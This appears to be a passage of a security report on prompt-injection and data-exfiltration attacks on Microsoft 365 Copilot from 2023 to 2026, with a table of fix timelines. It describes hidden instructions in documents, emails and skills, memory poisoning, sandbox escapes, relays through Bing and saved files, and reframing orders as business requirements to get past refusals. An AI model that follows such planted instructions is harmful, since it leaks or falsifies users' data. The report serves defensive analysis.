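He is right that a model can't be a guaranteed filter, but his argument doesn't apply to defences that don't rely on a model's judgement. An assistant has almost no legitimate reason to write white text on a white page. Word could block that formatting in anything Copilot produces, and the copied instructions would then have been visible at the end of the first-quarter report. Software could also list every figure in a draft that doesn't occur in the sources. Some would be legitimate totals and averages, but a list containing every figure in the report would be a clear warning. Copilot would still obey the instructions under both measures, but an employee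 could see that something had gone wrong before she shared the file.

In a June post about AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News, Microsoft wrote that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems should control access to memory.

### Wrong records and stolen ones

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which data theft violates, from integrity, which means that data are complete and correct. The attacks on work assistants in 2024 and 2025 mostly threatened confidentiality. Måløy's Word attack threatens integrity, and that changes which defences help.

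Blocking the channels that carry data out of a company doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to falsify a report, because the damage happens inside the company. Willison's lethal trifecta doesn't describe this attack, since the attacker needs only untrusted text and an assistant that can write documents.

Altering a file also does longer-lasting harm than stealing it. The owner of a stolen file can go on using it because it is still correct, whereas an altered file misleads everyone who relies on it or on documents based on it. Even if Microsoft found a complete fix, the halved figures would remain in every saved report. The company would have to find out which files Copilot had altered and what they should have contained, which is harder than closing a channel used to steal data.

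False summaries had caused a milder form of this problem since 2023. The invented approval of a supplier's price could cost money, but the correct information was still in the supplier's email and the contract. An assistant that edits the contract can remove the correct information from it.

Måløy had earlier found three ways for an outside email to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. According to iTnews, he could change appointment times in a daily summary, put internal material into a reply to the attacker, and make Copilot report a cyberattack on the company by planting fake tool output. The second method steals information, while the other two only mislead. Microsoft assigned these findings a CVE and titled its advisory *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*. Two years earlier, it had seen no need for urgent work when an email changed Copilot's answer about Einstein's university.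 Microsoft may now take false answers more seriously, or it may have assigned the CVE because of the theft.

The Outlook fix relies on a tag that Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, can add to messages from outside senders. The tag lets Microsoft's software isolate the untrusted text before Copilot receives it. An administrator has to turn the tagging on, so a company that missed the advisory might still have been exposed.

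In Word, the only remaining protection was for users to read the document carefully. The Next Web remarks that checking everything Copilot touches is "not far from doing the work yourself". Checking only the amounts, names and account numbers against the accounts would take much less time than checking every sentence, and silent changes to these details do the most damage.

### Instructions that Copilot remembers

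An assistant's memory, like a document, can preserve an instruction after the conversation that introduced it ends. During 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot a long-term memory, on by default, which stores facts and preferences for later conversations. Johann Rehberger showed that a document could be used to write to this memory, in a set of attacks he called Copirate 365 and presented at DEF CON in Singapore. Microsoft registered the flaws as CVE-2026-24299.

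Embrace The Red describes a demonstration in which the user asks Copilot to summarize a biography of Einstein. Copilot gives a normal summary and ends by asking whether it was helpful. When the user answers yes or no, Copilot stores a memory that the attacker wrote. The only sign is a small notice that Copilot has updated its memory. The same method could delete memories. Nassi and colleagues used the same delayed trigger on Gemini.

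The false memory affected every later conversation, even those with no malicious document, until someone removed it. In one demonstration, Copilot followed the attacker's preference for replies in Chinese. A more harmful memory made it leak any password or code that the user mentioned.

Rehberger got the data out through a feature Microsoft had added in the autumn of 2025, which let Copilot write a small web page and preview it inside the chat. Microsoft had made the preview remove ordinary images, because a browser fetches an image from a web address and that address can carry data out. But a page's style sheet, which sets its appearance, can also load background pictures and fonts. The browser fetches a font from a web address too, so a font's address could carry data out in the same way.

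Copilot's content security policy should have blocked the request. Rehberger found that the policy differed between the Microsoft sites where Copilot ran, and that it restricted font sources less than image sources. The font worked in Word on the desktop, Word online and Excel.

The last obstacle was that Copilot normally showed the page's code and left the user to switch to the preview. Rehberger's instructions included a request to show the preview, and Copilot did so. In the finished attack on Word, the user opened a document the attacker had shared and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot then searched for a particular email, put its text into the font's address and displayed the preview.

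Rehberger reported the preview problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. Microsoft had reported the memory problems as fixed in December. It paid Rehberger a bounty but did not pay Adam Logue, whose attack through diagrams came a few months too early to qualify for the bounty programme.

The memory fix was probably less complete than the other fix, since Rehberger thinks it consisted of more training and filtering. In June 2026 Måløy disclosed another attack, in which a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary. Microsoft fixed that too, for all customers at once.

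Tracking outside text throughout a conversation would stop most delayed triggers, but not instructions stored in memory, because a new conversation starts with an empty record and the memory looks like the user's own preference. The text's source would have to be saved with the memory, just as it would have to be kept with instructions copied from one Word report to the next.

Rehberger suggests a simpler rule. The assistant should save a memory automatically only when the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise propose it and wait. He also criticises Microsoft for keeping no record of changes to Copilot's memory. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, these actions created no entries in the audit log, so companies had no entries to search if they wanted to know whether anyone had planted a memory before the fix.

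For leaks through web addresses, he points to a measure that Google and OpenAI use, though he doubts Copilot has it. Their assistants open an address on their own only if it is already in the company's index of public pages. An address containing a stolen password is new, so it isn't in the index. An attacker could still leak data by having the assistant choose which existing page to open, as Bargury did with quarterly earnings, but this leaks a few bits at a time rather than a whole email.

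### A message the user sends to herself

Copilot Cowork carries out longer tasks on its own, with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asked before sensitive actions "like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) discussed on 26 May, found that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages without asking if the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

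The exception meant that even a message to oneself could leak data, because Outlook and Teams could load outside images when the user opened it. The address of such an image could carry data to an attacker, as it had in Bard in 2023. Microsoft had spent three years closing that channel in Copilot's answers, but Cowork could get round the restrictions by putting its answer in an Outlook or Teams message.

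This attack could take more data than earlier ones, which took only an email subject or a login code because a web address has room for only a few lines of text. Cowork could obtain download links that let anyone who had them fetch a file without logging in, and PromptArmor put those links into the image addresses. When the user opened the message, the attacker received the links and could download the complete files, which in the demonstration included financial and personal data.

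The instructions came from a skill, a file that tells Cowork how to do a certain kind of task. Users find skills online and upload them, and Cowork loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive, where administrators have little oversight. Five of the 81 lines in PromptArmor's skill were malicious, and they described the leak as a way of adding document previews to a message. When the user asked for a review of her week's work, Cowork used the skill, and nobody had to approve anything. Cowork's account of its actions didn't show her what the message contained.

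The attack succeeded in all five trials, but an attack that worked 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about once in 20 attempts. A skill also consists of instructions that the assistant is supposed to follow, so the assistant is more likely to follow five malicious lines there than in a stranger's email. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't depend on where the instructions come from, but all five trials used the skill.

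Cowork normally chose between two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, the same instructions worked. The model searched more thoroughly and also took every document the user had worked on with Cowork that week.

Users can also schedule recurring tasks, such as the weekly review. Cowork would then collect new links every week with nobody watching, although the files would still be safe until the user opened the message.

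PromptArmor published the finding to warn users about the product's design, not just a single bug. Its report doesn't mention a reply from Microsoft. It recommends that administrators limit what each employee can open, and block downloads of files that are on sensitive sites or have a certain label. Blocking downloads is inconvenient because people can then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it gains from such worries, but it describes the attack in enough detail for Microsoft or a customer to check.

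Asking the user to approve messages to herself would have helped only if the approval request showed the hidden image addresses. Blocking messages written by an assistant from loading any external content would be more reliable. Microsoft's rule was based on who would receive the message, so it did not prevent a leak caused by what the message did when she opened it.

### When a document can start a program

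Language models are poor at long calculations, so many assistants write a short program and run it. Since nobody can be sure what the model will write, the program runs in a sandbox that should have no contact with the internet. Two attacks made public in August 2026 escaped Copilot's sandboxes.

The first was again on Cowork. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that a separate Microsoft service moved files in and out of the sandbox. This service had internet access and accepted the address of the file to move, so a program in the sandbox could give it an address on the attacker's server. The server replied with a file of commands. The program ran them and sent the results back as part of the next address.

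In the demonstration, the user asked Cowork to compare a contract with a proposal and chose a skill she had found online. The skill produced the comparison but also started the attacker's program, which let him read her Outlook messages and SharePoint files. Pressing the stop button ended Cowork's turn but left the program running. The attack is closer to ordinary malware than to indirect prompt injection, because the malicious code was already in the skill. However, PromptArmor says a prompt injection could have used the same route. PromptArmor reported the problem on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

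The weakness is the one EchoLeak exploited in Teams. ReLeak, another attack of 2026, also got data out of a code sandbox.

*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes the second attack, which needed only a document. Researchers at the data security company Rubrik put hidden instructions into a file that made Copilot run their code. Copilot had a safety check that refused code for inspecting the sandbox, so the researchers packed such code inside what looked like a harmless speed test. Copilot ran it, though occasionally it unpacked the code first, looked at it and refused.

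The rest of the attack resembled a conventional break-in. The researchers used one flaw to gain full control inside the sandbox and another to escape to the computer that hosted it. They then set up a connection between that computer and themselves. The public register lists the escape as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the attacker wrote his instructions in advance, without knowing what the victim's mailbox contained. ChatMate's connection let him type a request to the victim's Copilot, read the complete answer and decide what to ask next. For example, he could ask for a list of recent emails, see one about a merger, and then ask for the contract. The victim did not have to do anything after asking the first question about the document.

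Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution" and describes ChatMate as its first public example. He acknowledges that the idea closely resembles Reprompt, an attack by the security company Varonis on Copilot's ordinary internet access, in which a server chose each new instruction based on Copilot's last reply. In ChatMate, a person could conduct the conversation instead of a server.

A two-way channel also lets an outsider see how Copilot responds and revise a request it refuses. This kind of feedback made the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues so effective.

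Microsoft can completely fix a sandbox escape because ordinary software can enforce a clear rule that no program inside the sandbox may contact an unknown server. It could also stop the file service from accepting any address a program supplies. There is no such rule to enforce against the Word attack, because Copilot is supposed to read the market analysis and write the report, and the attack has it do both with the wrong sentences.

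## June to December 2026: leaks through Microsoft's own services

Between June and December 2026, two groups of researchers showed that Microsoft's own servers could carry data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security company Varonis sent the data through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak, also used Bing, as well as the software that processes saved files and the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft fixed these flaws before the researchers published them.

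### A link to a genuine Microsoft page

In SearchLeak, the attack Varonis published in June, the instruction came in a link rather than in an email or document that Copilot read. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that when the victim clicked the link, its address passed a request to Copilot's Enterprise Search, which ran the request as if she had typed it. The request told Copilot to find something in her mailbox or files and put it into the address of an image.

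Copilot displayed its answer as the model wrote it, and the browser tried to load the image during that time, presumably before Copilot's filter could remove it. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. The image's address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which the content security policy allowed. Bing then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

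*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes, emails and meeting details among the data an attacker could take. The Next Web points out that anti-phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real microsoft.com page. The address would also have reassured an employee who checked it before clicking.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium) because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high) on the basis that the victim didn't have to do anything, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). That difference is enough to explain the gap. For an easy attack over a network that needs no account and does serious harm only by exposing data, the CVSS formula gives 6.43 if the user has to act and 7.48 if not, which are rounded up to 6.5 and 7.5. Microsoft's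 score seems right, since the attack didn't work without the click.

Yet Microsoft also marked the flaw critical, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) notes. The severity scale Microsoft published in 2023 reserved that rating for injections that needed no user action, so the company had either changed the scale or read it more strictly. TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10, which matches neither CVSS score.

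Varonis found two other attacks delivered through links, Reprompt and CoSnitch, on the consumer version of Copilot. For CoSnitch, the researchers asked Copilot why their requests failed and used its explanations to find a way past its defences, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft heard about CoSnitch in December 2025 and, according to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*, fixed it on 18 August 2026.

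### An order phrased as a business requirement

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three zero-click ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, which was called Aim Labs until Cato Networks bought its parent company in September 2025.

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak starts with an email that Copilot processes when an employee asks it something. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Copilot could then follow the email's instructions, look up confidential information that the employee was allowed to see, and send it out. She didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything.

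Copilot refused a direct order in the email but complied when Cato presented the same order as a routine business requirement for finishing the user's task, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

This works because the attacker's requirement has the same form as a legitimate one. A supplier may write that every reply must quote an order number, and an employee who asks Copilot to draft a reply wants the number in it. The attacker's requirement makes Copilot send the employee's data to a stranger.

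Similar phrasing had worked for Nasr and colleagues in their tests and for Måløy in his Word attack. A model that has learned to refuse blunt orders may therefore still obey an instruction that seems to be part of its job. The published accounts of Cato's result don't include how often Copilot obeyed.

Cato used AI agents to look for these weaknesses. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agents, directed by researchers, wrote test attacks, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Nasr and colleagues had automated their searches in much the same way, but against defences in a laboratory rather than a finished product. For EchoLeak, the team had spent about three months working out how Copilot behaved, and agents could reduce that effort for criminals too.

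### An image, a saved file and a program

Cato found three ways to leak data. In the first, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically from Bing, and a Bing server passed the data on to the attacker.

Press accounts disagree about which Microsoft service passed on the data. TechRadar names Teams, but Infosecurity Magazine, Antipov and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing. TechRadar probably confused ReLeak with EchoLeak, which did use Teams. It also writes that Microsoft introduced a content security policy after EchoLeak, although Aim already had to get past one in EchoLeak itself.

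ReLeak's use of Bing is awkward for Microsoft because SearchLeak had also sent data out through Bing. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, before Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Antipov calls the two channels similar, which leaves open whether they used the same feature. If they did, Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak dealt with the click or the race condition but left the relay working. Otherwise, Microsoft closed one relay in Bing without finding another.

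The second channel used Microsoft's servers instead of the browser. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address, and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background, and one of the servers visited the link. In Cato's tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

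Because of the delay, data could leak even after a user noticed something odd and closed the chat. Once Copilot had saved the file, she could stop the leak only by deleting the file within those few minutes. As with ShadowLeak, the provider's server made the request, so neither a content security policy nor the company's own network could block it. In ShadowLeak the AI agent opened the address itself, but here a separate service with no language model opened it, so even a Copilot that never visited web addresses could have leaked data this way.

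The third channel was the sandbox where Copilot runs Python code. According to Antipov, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. TechRadar explains that the sandbox had settings that directed programs to send their traffic through an intermediary. When Cato had Copilot remove those settings, the code could connect to the internet directly. The barrier therefore depended on settings that the program could change. A firewall outside the sandbox would have blocked the connection whatever the program did.

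Rubrik had escaped from Copilot's sandbox earlier in the year with an attack called ChatMate. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 reward. By late August, Cato had reported another way out of the sandbox. Other AI agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can run code in the same kind of sandbox, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

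Microsoft first rated the sandbox flaw 7.4 out of 10, then raised the score to 8.6. Under the CVSS formula, an easy network attack that exposes data beyond the faulty component scores 7.4 if the user has to take part and 8.6 if not. Microsoft may therefore have first counted the employee's question to Copilot as taking part and then changed its mind. That would be consistent with its score for EchoLeak, which also needed a question but no click.

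The three channels worked independently, so closing one left the other two open. Microsoft closed the sandbox channel on 17 September, the file channel on 11 November and the image channel on 15 November. An attacker who knew about all three could have kept stealing data for another eight weeks after the first fix.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak compared

The same team attacked the same product twice, about a year and a half apart, so comparing the two attacks gives a rough measure of what changed.

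| Barrier | EchoLeak, reported January 2025 | ReLeak, reported July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection defences | Missed instructions written as work requests | Refused a direct order but accepted a business requirement |
| Reach of an outside email | Whatever was already in the context | Other data that Copilot could look up for the employee |
| Filter for links and images | Missed addresses written in footnote form | Let through an image, and links in saved files |
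| Content security policy | Allowed Teams, which passed on the data | Allowed Bing, and didn't apply to saved files or code |
| Network ban in the code sandbox | Not part of the attack | Failed when code removed some settings |
| Approval by the user | Copilot didn't ask | Copilot didn't ask |

Microsoft had closed the Teams relay, and it reportedly removed footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content. It also told Fortune (2025) that it was adding further "defense-in-depth measures". Reddy and Gujral had recommended a stricter content security policy, which might have blocked the image channel if it had excluded Bing, but would not have blocked the file or the code.

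Two of the three exit channels depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run programs. Customers want both functions, but each brought in other Microsoft software that could contact the internet. The engineers who wrote OneDrive's background service presumably never expected that a stranger could choose the links in an employee's files.

The email's wider reach matters at least as much as the new ways to get data out, because the attacker no longer had to rely on the employee's own question to retrieve something valuable.

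Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for companies' AI assistants and agents, so it gains if customers believe Microsoft's defences are inadequate. The attacks are still evidence, because Microsoft accepted the flaws as vulnerabilities and fixed them.

Part of the criticism is too harsh. Copilot refused the direct order, and nobody else has found a reliable way to make a model ignore every hidden instruction. The researchers also had better tools in 2026, since their agents could learn from refusals. We can't tell from three successful chains how many attempts failed. Copilot could be harder to attack than in 2025 and still be vulnerable to a team this skilled.

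Cato's complaint is more convincing about rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft's control for keeping outside email out of Copilot's answers was still in preview more than a year after its planned release. With the control on, Copilot would have ignored Cato's email if it came from an outside address, and all three chains would have failed at the first step. Companies that need summaries of customers' email might have left the control off, but the others had no finished version to turn on.

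Microsoft also knew from EchoLeak that a trusted server could relay data to an untrusted one. It could have looked for every service that fetches an address supplied by someone else and restricted those that Copilot's output could reach. Microsoft has so many services that this would have been a large job, but Bing was an obvious place to look, especially after SearchLeak.

### How long repairs took and what they changed

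The table below lists the main cases in which a hidden instruction arrived in an email, document, message or calendar entry. It omits cases without usable dates, as well as SearchLeak, Reprompt and CoSnitch, which began with a link. The number of days is an estimate where only a month or a range is known. A dash means the accounts of the case included no CVE.

| Case and vendor | Reported | Fixed | Days | CVE and score | What the fix changed |
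|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, shared document (Google) | 19 September 2023 | October 2023 | About 30 | – | Exit, apparently by filtering addresses |
| Copilot, invisible characters (Microsoft) | 10 February 2024 | By 2 July 2024 | Up to 143 | – | Exit, apparently by not displaying links |
| Slack AI (Slack) | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | 6 | – | Not disclosed |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 120 | CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 | Exit, mainly |
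| Gemini invitations (Google) | 22 February 2025 | Before the August 2025 talk | Up to about 160 | – | Both, with confirmations and a better classifier |
| GeminiJack (Google) | June 2025 | By December 2025 | Up to about 180 | – | How the search handled retrieved text |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 50 | – | Not disclosed |
| Copilot, diagrams (Microsoft) | 15 August 2025 | By September 2025 | Under 50 | – | Exit, by removing live links |
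| Copilot, page previews (Microsoft) | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 | CVE-2026-24299 | Exit |
| Copilot, email summaries (Microsoft) | 23 January 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 47 | CVE-2026-26133 | Partly an exit |
| ChatMate (Microsoft) | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 60 | CVE-2026-32193, 8.8 | Exit, by repairing the sandbox |
| Copilot in Word (Microsoft) | 6 March 2026 | Still open on 28 July 2026 | More than 144 | – | Injection, first the wording and then the model |
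| ReLeak, image (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 | CVE-2026-124115 | Exit, apparently |
| ReLeak, saved file (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 | CVE-2026-124132 | Exit, apparently |
| ReLeak, code (Microsoft) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 | CVE-2026-78501, 8.6 | Exit, apparently |

Most of the repairs blocked a channel through which data could leak. Microsoft has not described its ReLeak fixes in detail, but it gave each of the three channels its own CVE and fixed each on a different day. If it had found a way to stop Copilot from following the instructions in the email, a single repair would have ended all three attacks.

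The Word case is the only one in the table where Microsoft relied entirely on making the injection fail, and the only one without a completed fix. Microsoft had little choice, because the attack falsified a report inside the company and had no outgoing channel to block. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports Måløy's view that customers can't fully solve the problem themselves. One case can't prove that such fixes always fail, but it is consistent with the tests in which attackers could revise their wording.

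The number of days a repair took is a poor guide to how hard the vendor worked. Slack took six days and Microsoft 140 for the page previews, but Slack has never explained its patch. Several of Microsoft's repairs took longer than the 90 days Måløy initially allowed, but the ReLeak sandbox repair did not. A sandbox flaw is an ordinary software fault with a known kind of remedy, which may explain why Microsoft closed that channel about eight weeks before the others.

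The table also overstates how often vendors fix flaws. Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, so flaws that a vendor is still working on or has declined to repair are less likely to appear. Måløy's attack is included only because he stopped waiting for a fix and published it.

Every CVE in the table belongs to Microsoft. This partly reflects how many researchers study Copilot, and may also mean that Microsoft registers more of its flaws than other vendors do. A company that compared work assistants by counting CVEs could therefore choose the vendor that discloses least. A CVE record may also contain little information. When Cato published ReLeak, the public records for the image and file channels were still empty, so customers had to rely on Cato's report.

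### Whether real attackers have used these methods

Researchers and vendors have reported no victims of these attacks. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting EchoLeak before it affected customers. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used CoSnitch in a real attack. Måløy's disclosure of the Word attack includes no reports of real use, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

These statements differ in value. Cato and Varonis can see only their own customers and tests. Microsoft can see much more, because a machine it ran made the final request to the attacker in all three ReLeak chains. It could search its records for such requests if it keeps them long enough. A statement that it knows of no victims would be much stronger if Microsoft also explained what it had searched and how far back the records went.

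A victim would probably not have noticed ReLeak. If Copilot used the image channel, the company's network would record only an ordinary visit to Bing. The request that followed the saved file and the one from the sandbox both went out from Microsoft's servers. The attacker's email would stay in the mailbox unless someone deleted it, but an investigator searching for suspicious instructions would find what looked like a supplier's requirements. The saved file might be the best clue, since its link contains the stolen data. Audit logs would have helped only if they recorded what Copilot retrieved and did, and some had gaps.

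The less likely victims or vendors are to notice an attack, the less the lack of known victims proves. As an invented example, if 20 attacks had succeeded and each independently had a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 20 went unnoticed would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each had a 50% chance of being noticed, it would be about one in a million.

The same calculation shows how many attacks the silence can rule out. If each attack had a 50% chance of being noticed, five attacks would have only about a 3% chance of all going unnoticed, so silence would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If each had a 5% chance of being noticed, it would take 59 attacks for the chance of all going unnoticed to fall just below 5%. Nobody has measured the real chance of noticing an attack, but it is probably low for a single company because of how these attacks are hidden.

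There are other reasons to think that real attacks have been rare. Google's Andy Wen said in 2025 that they were exceedingly rare, and Google can see a great deal of email. Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so a published attack has usually stopped working for every customer by the time criminals read about it. With software that customers install themselves, criminals can often exploit a flaw for months against companies that haven't updated. Anyone who wants to steal data through Copilot has to find a new chain, while an ordinary phishing email with a fake login page still works on many people.

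These reasons apply less to spies than to thieves. A government that wanted one company's merger plans would have the resources to look for a new chain and strong reason to keep it secret. AI agents like Cato's also reduce the work of finding one, so the rarity of attacks in 2025 is weak evidence that they will be rare in 2027.

People outside laboratories have hidden instructions for AI systems, for example in white text in academic papers. The people who wrote those prompts did not need a way to send data out or knowledge of a particular product, and they had an obvious reward. Making a work assistant give false answers is similar. A supplier who hid a sentence in an invoice to make Copilot describe a price as approved would need none of the skill that went into ReLeak, and the company might take the result for an ordinary AI mistake.

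Microsoft could get better figures from Defender for Office 365, which scans incoming email, by counting attempts even when no data leaks. The count would include researchers' tests and harmless emails wrongly flagged by Defender, and it would miss instructions that read like ordinary business messages. Even so, a hand-checked sample of the quarantined emails would give more evidence about real attackers than another statement that no victims are known.
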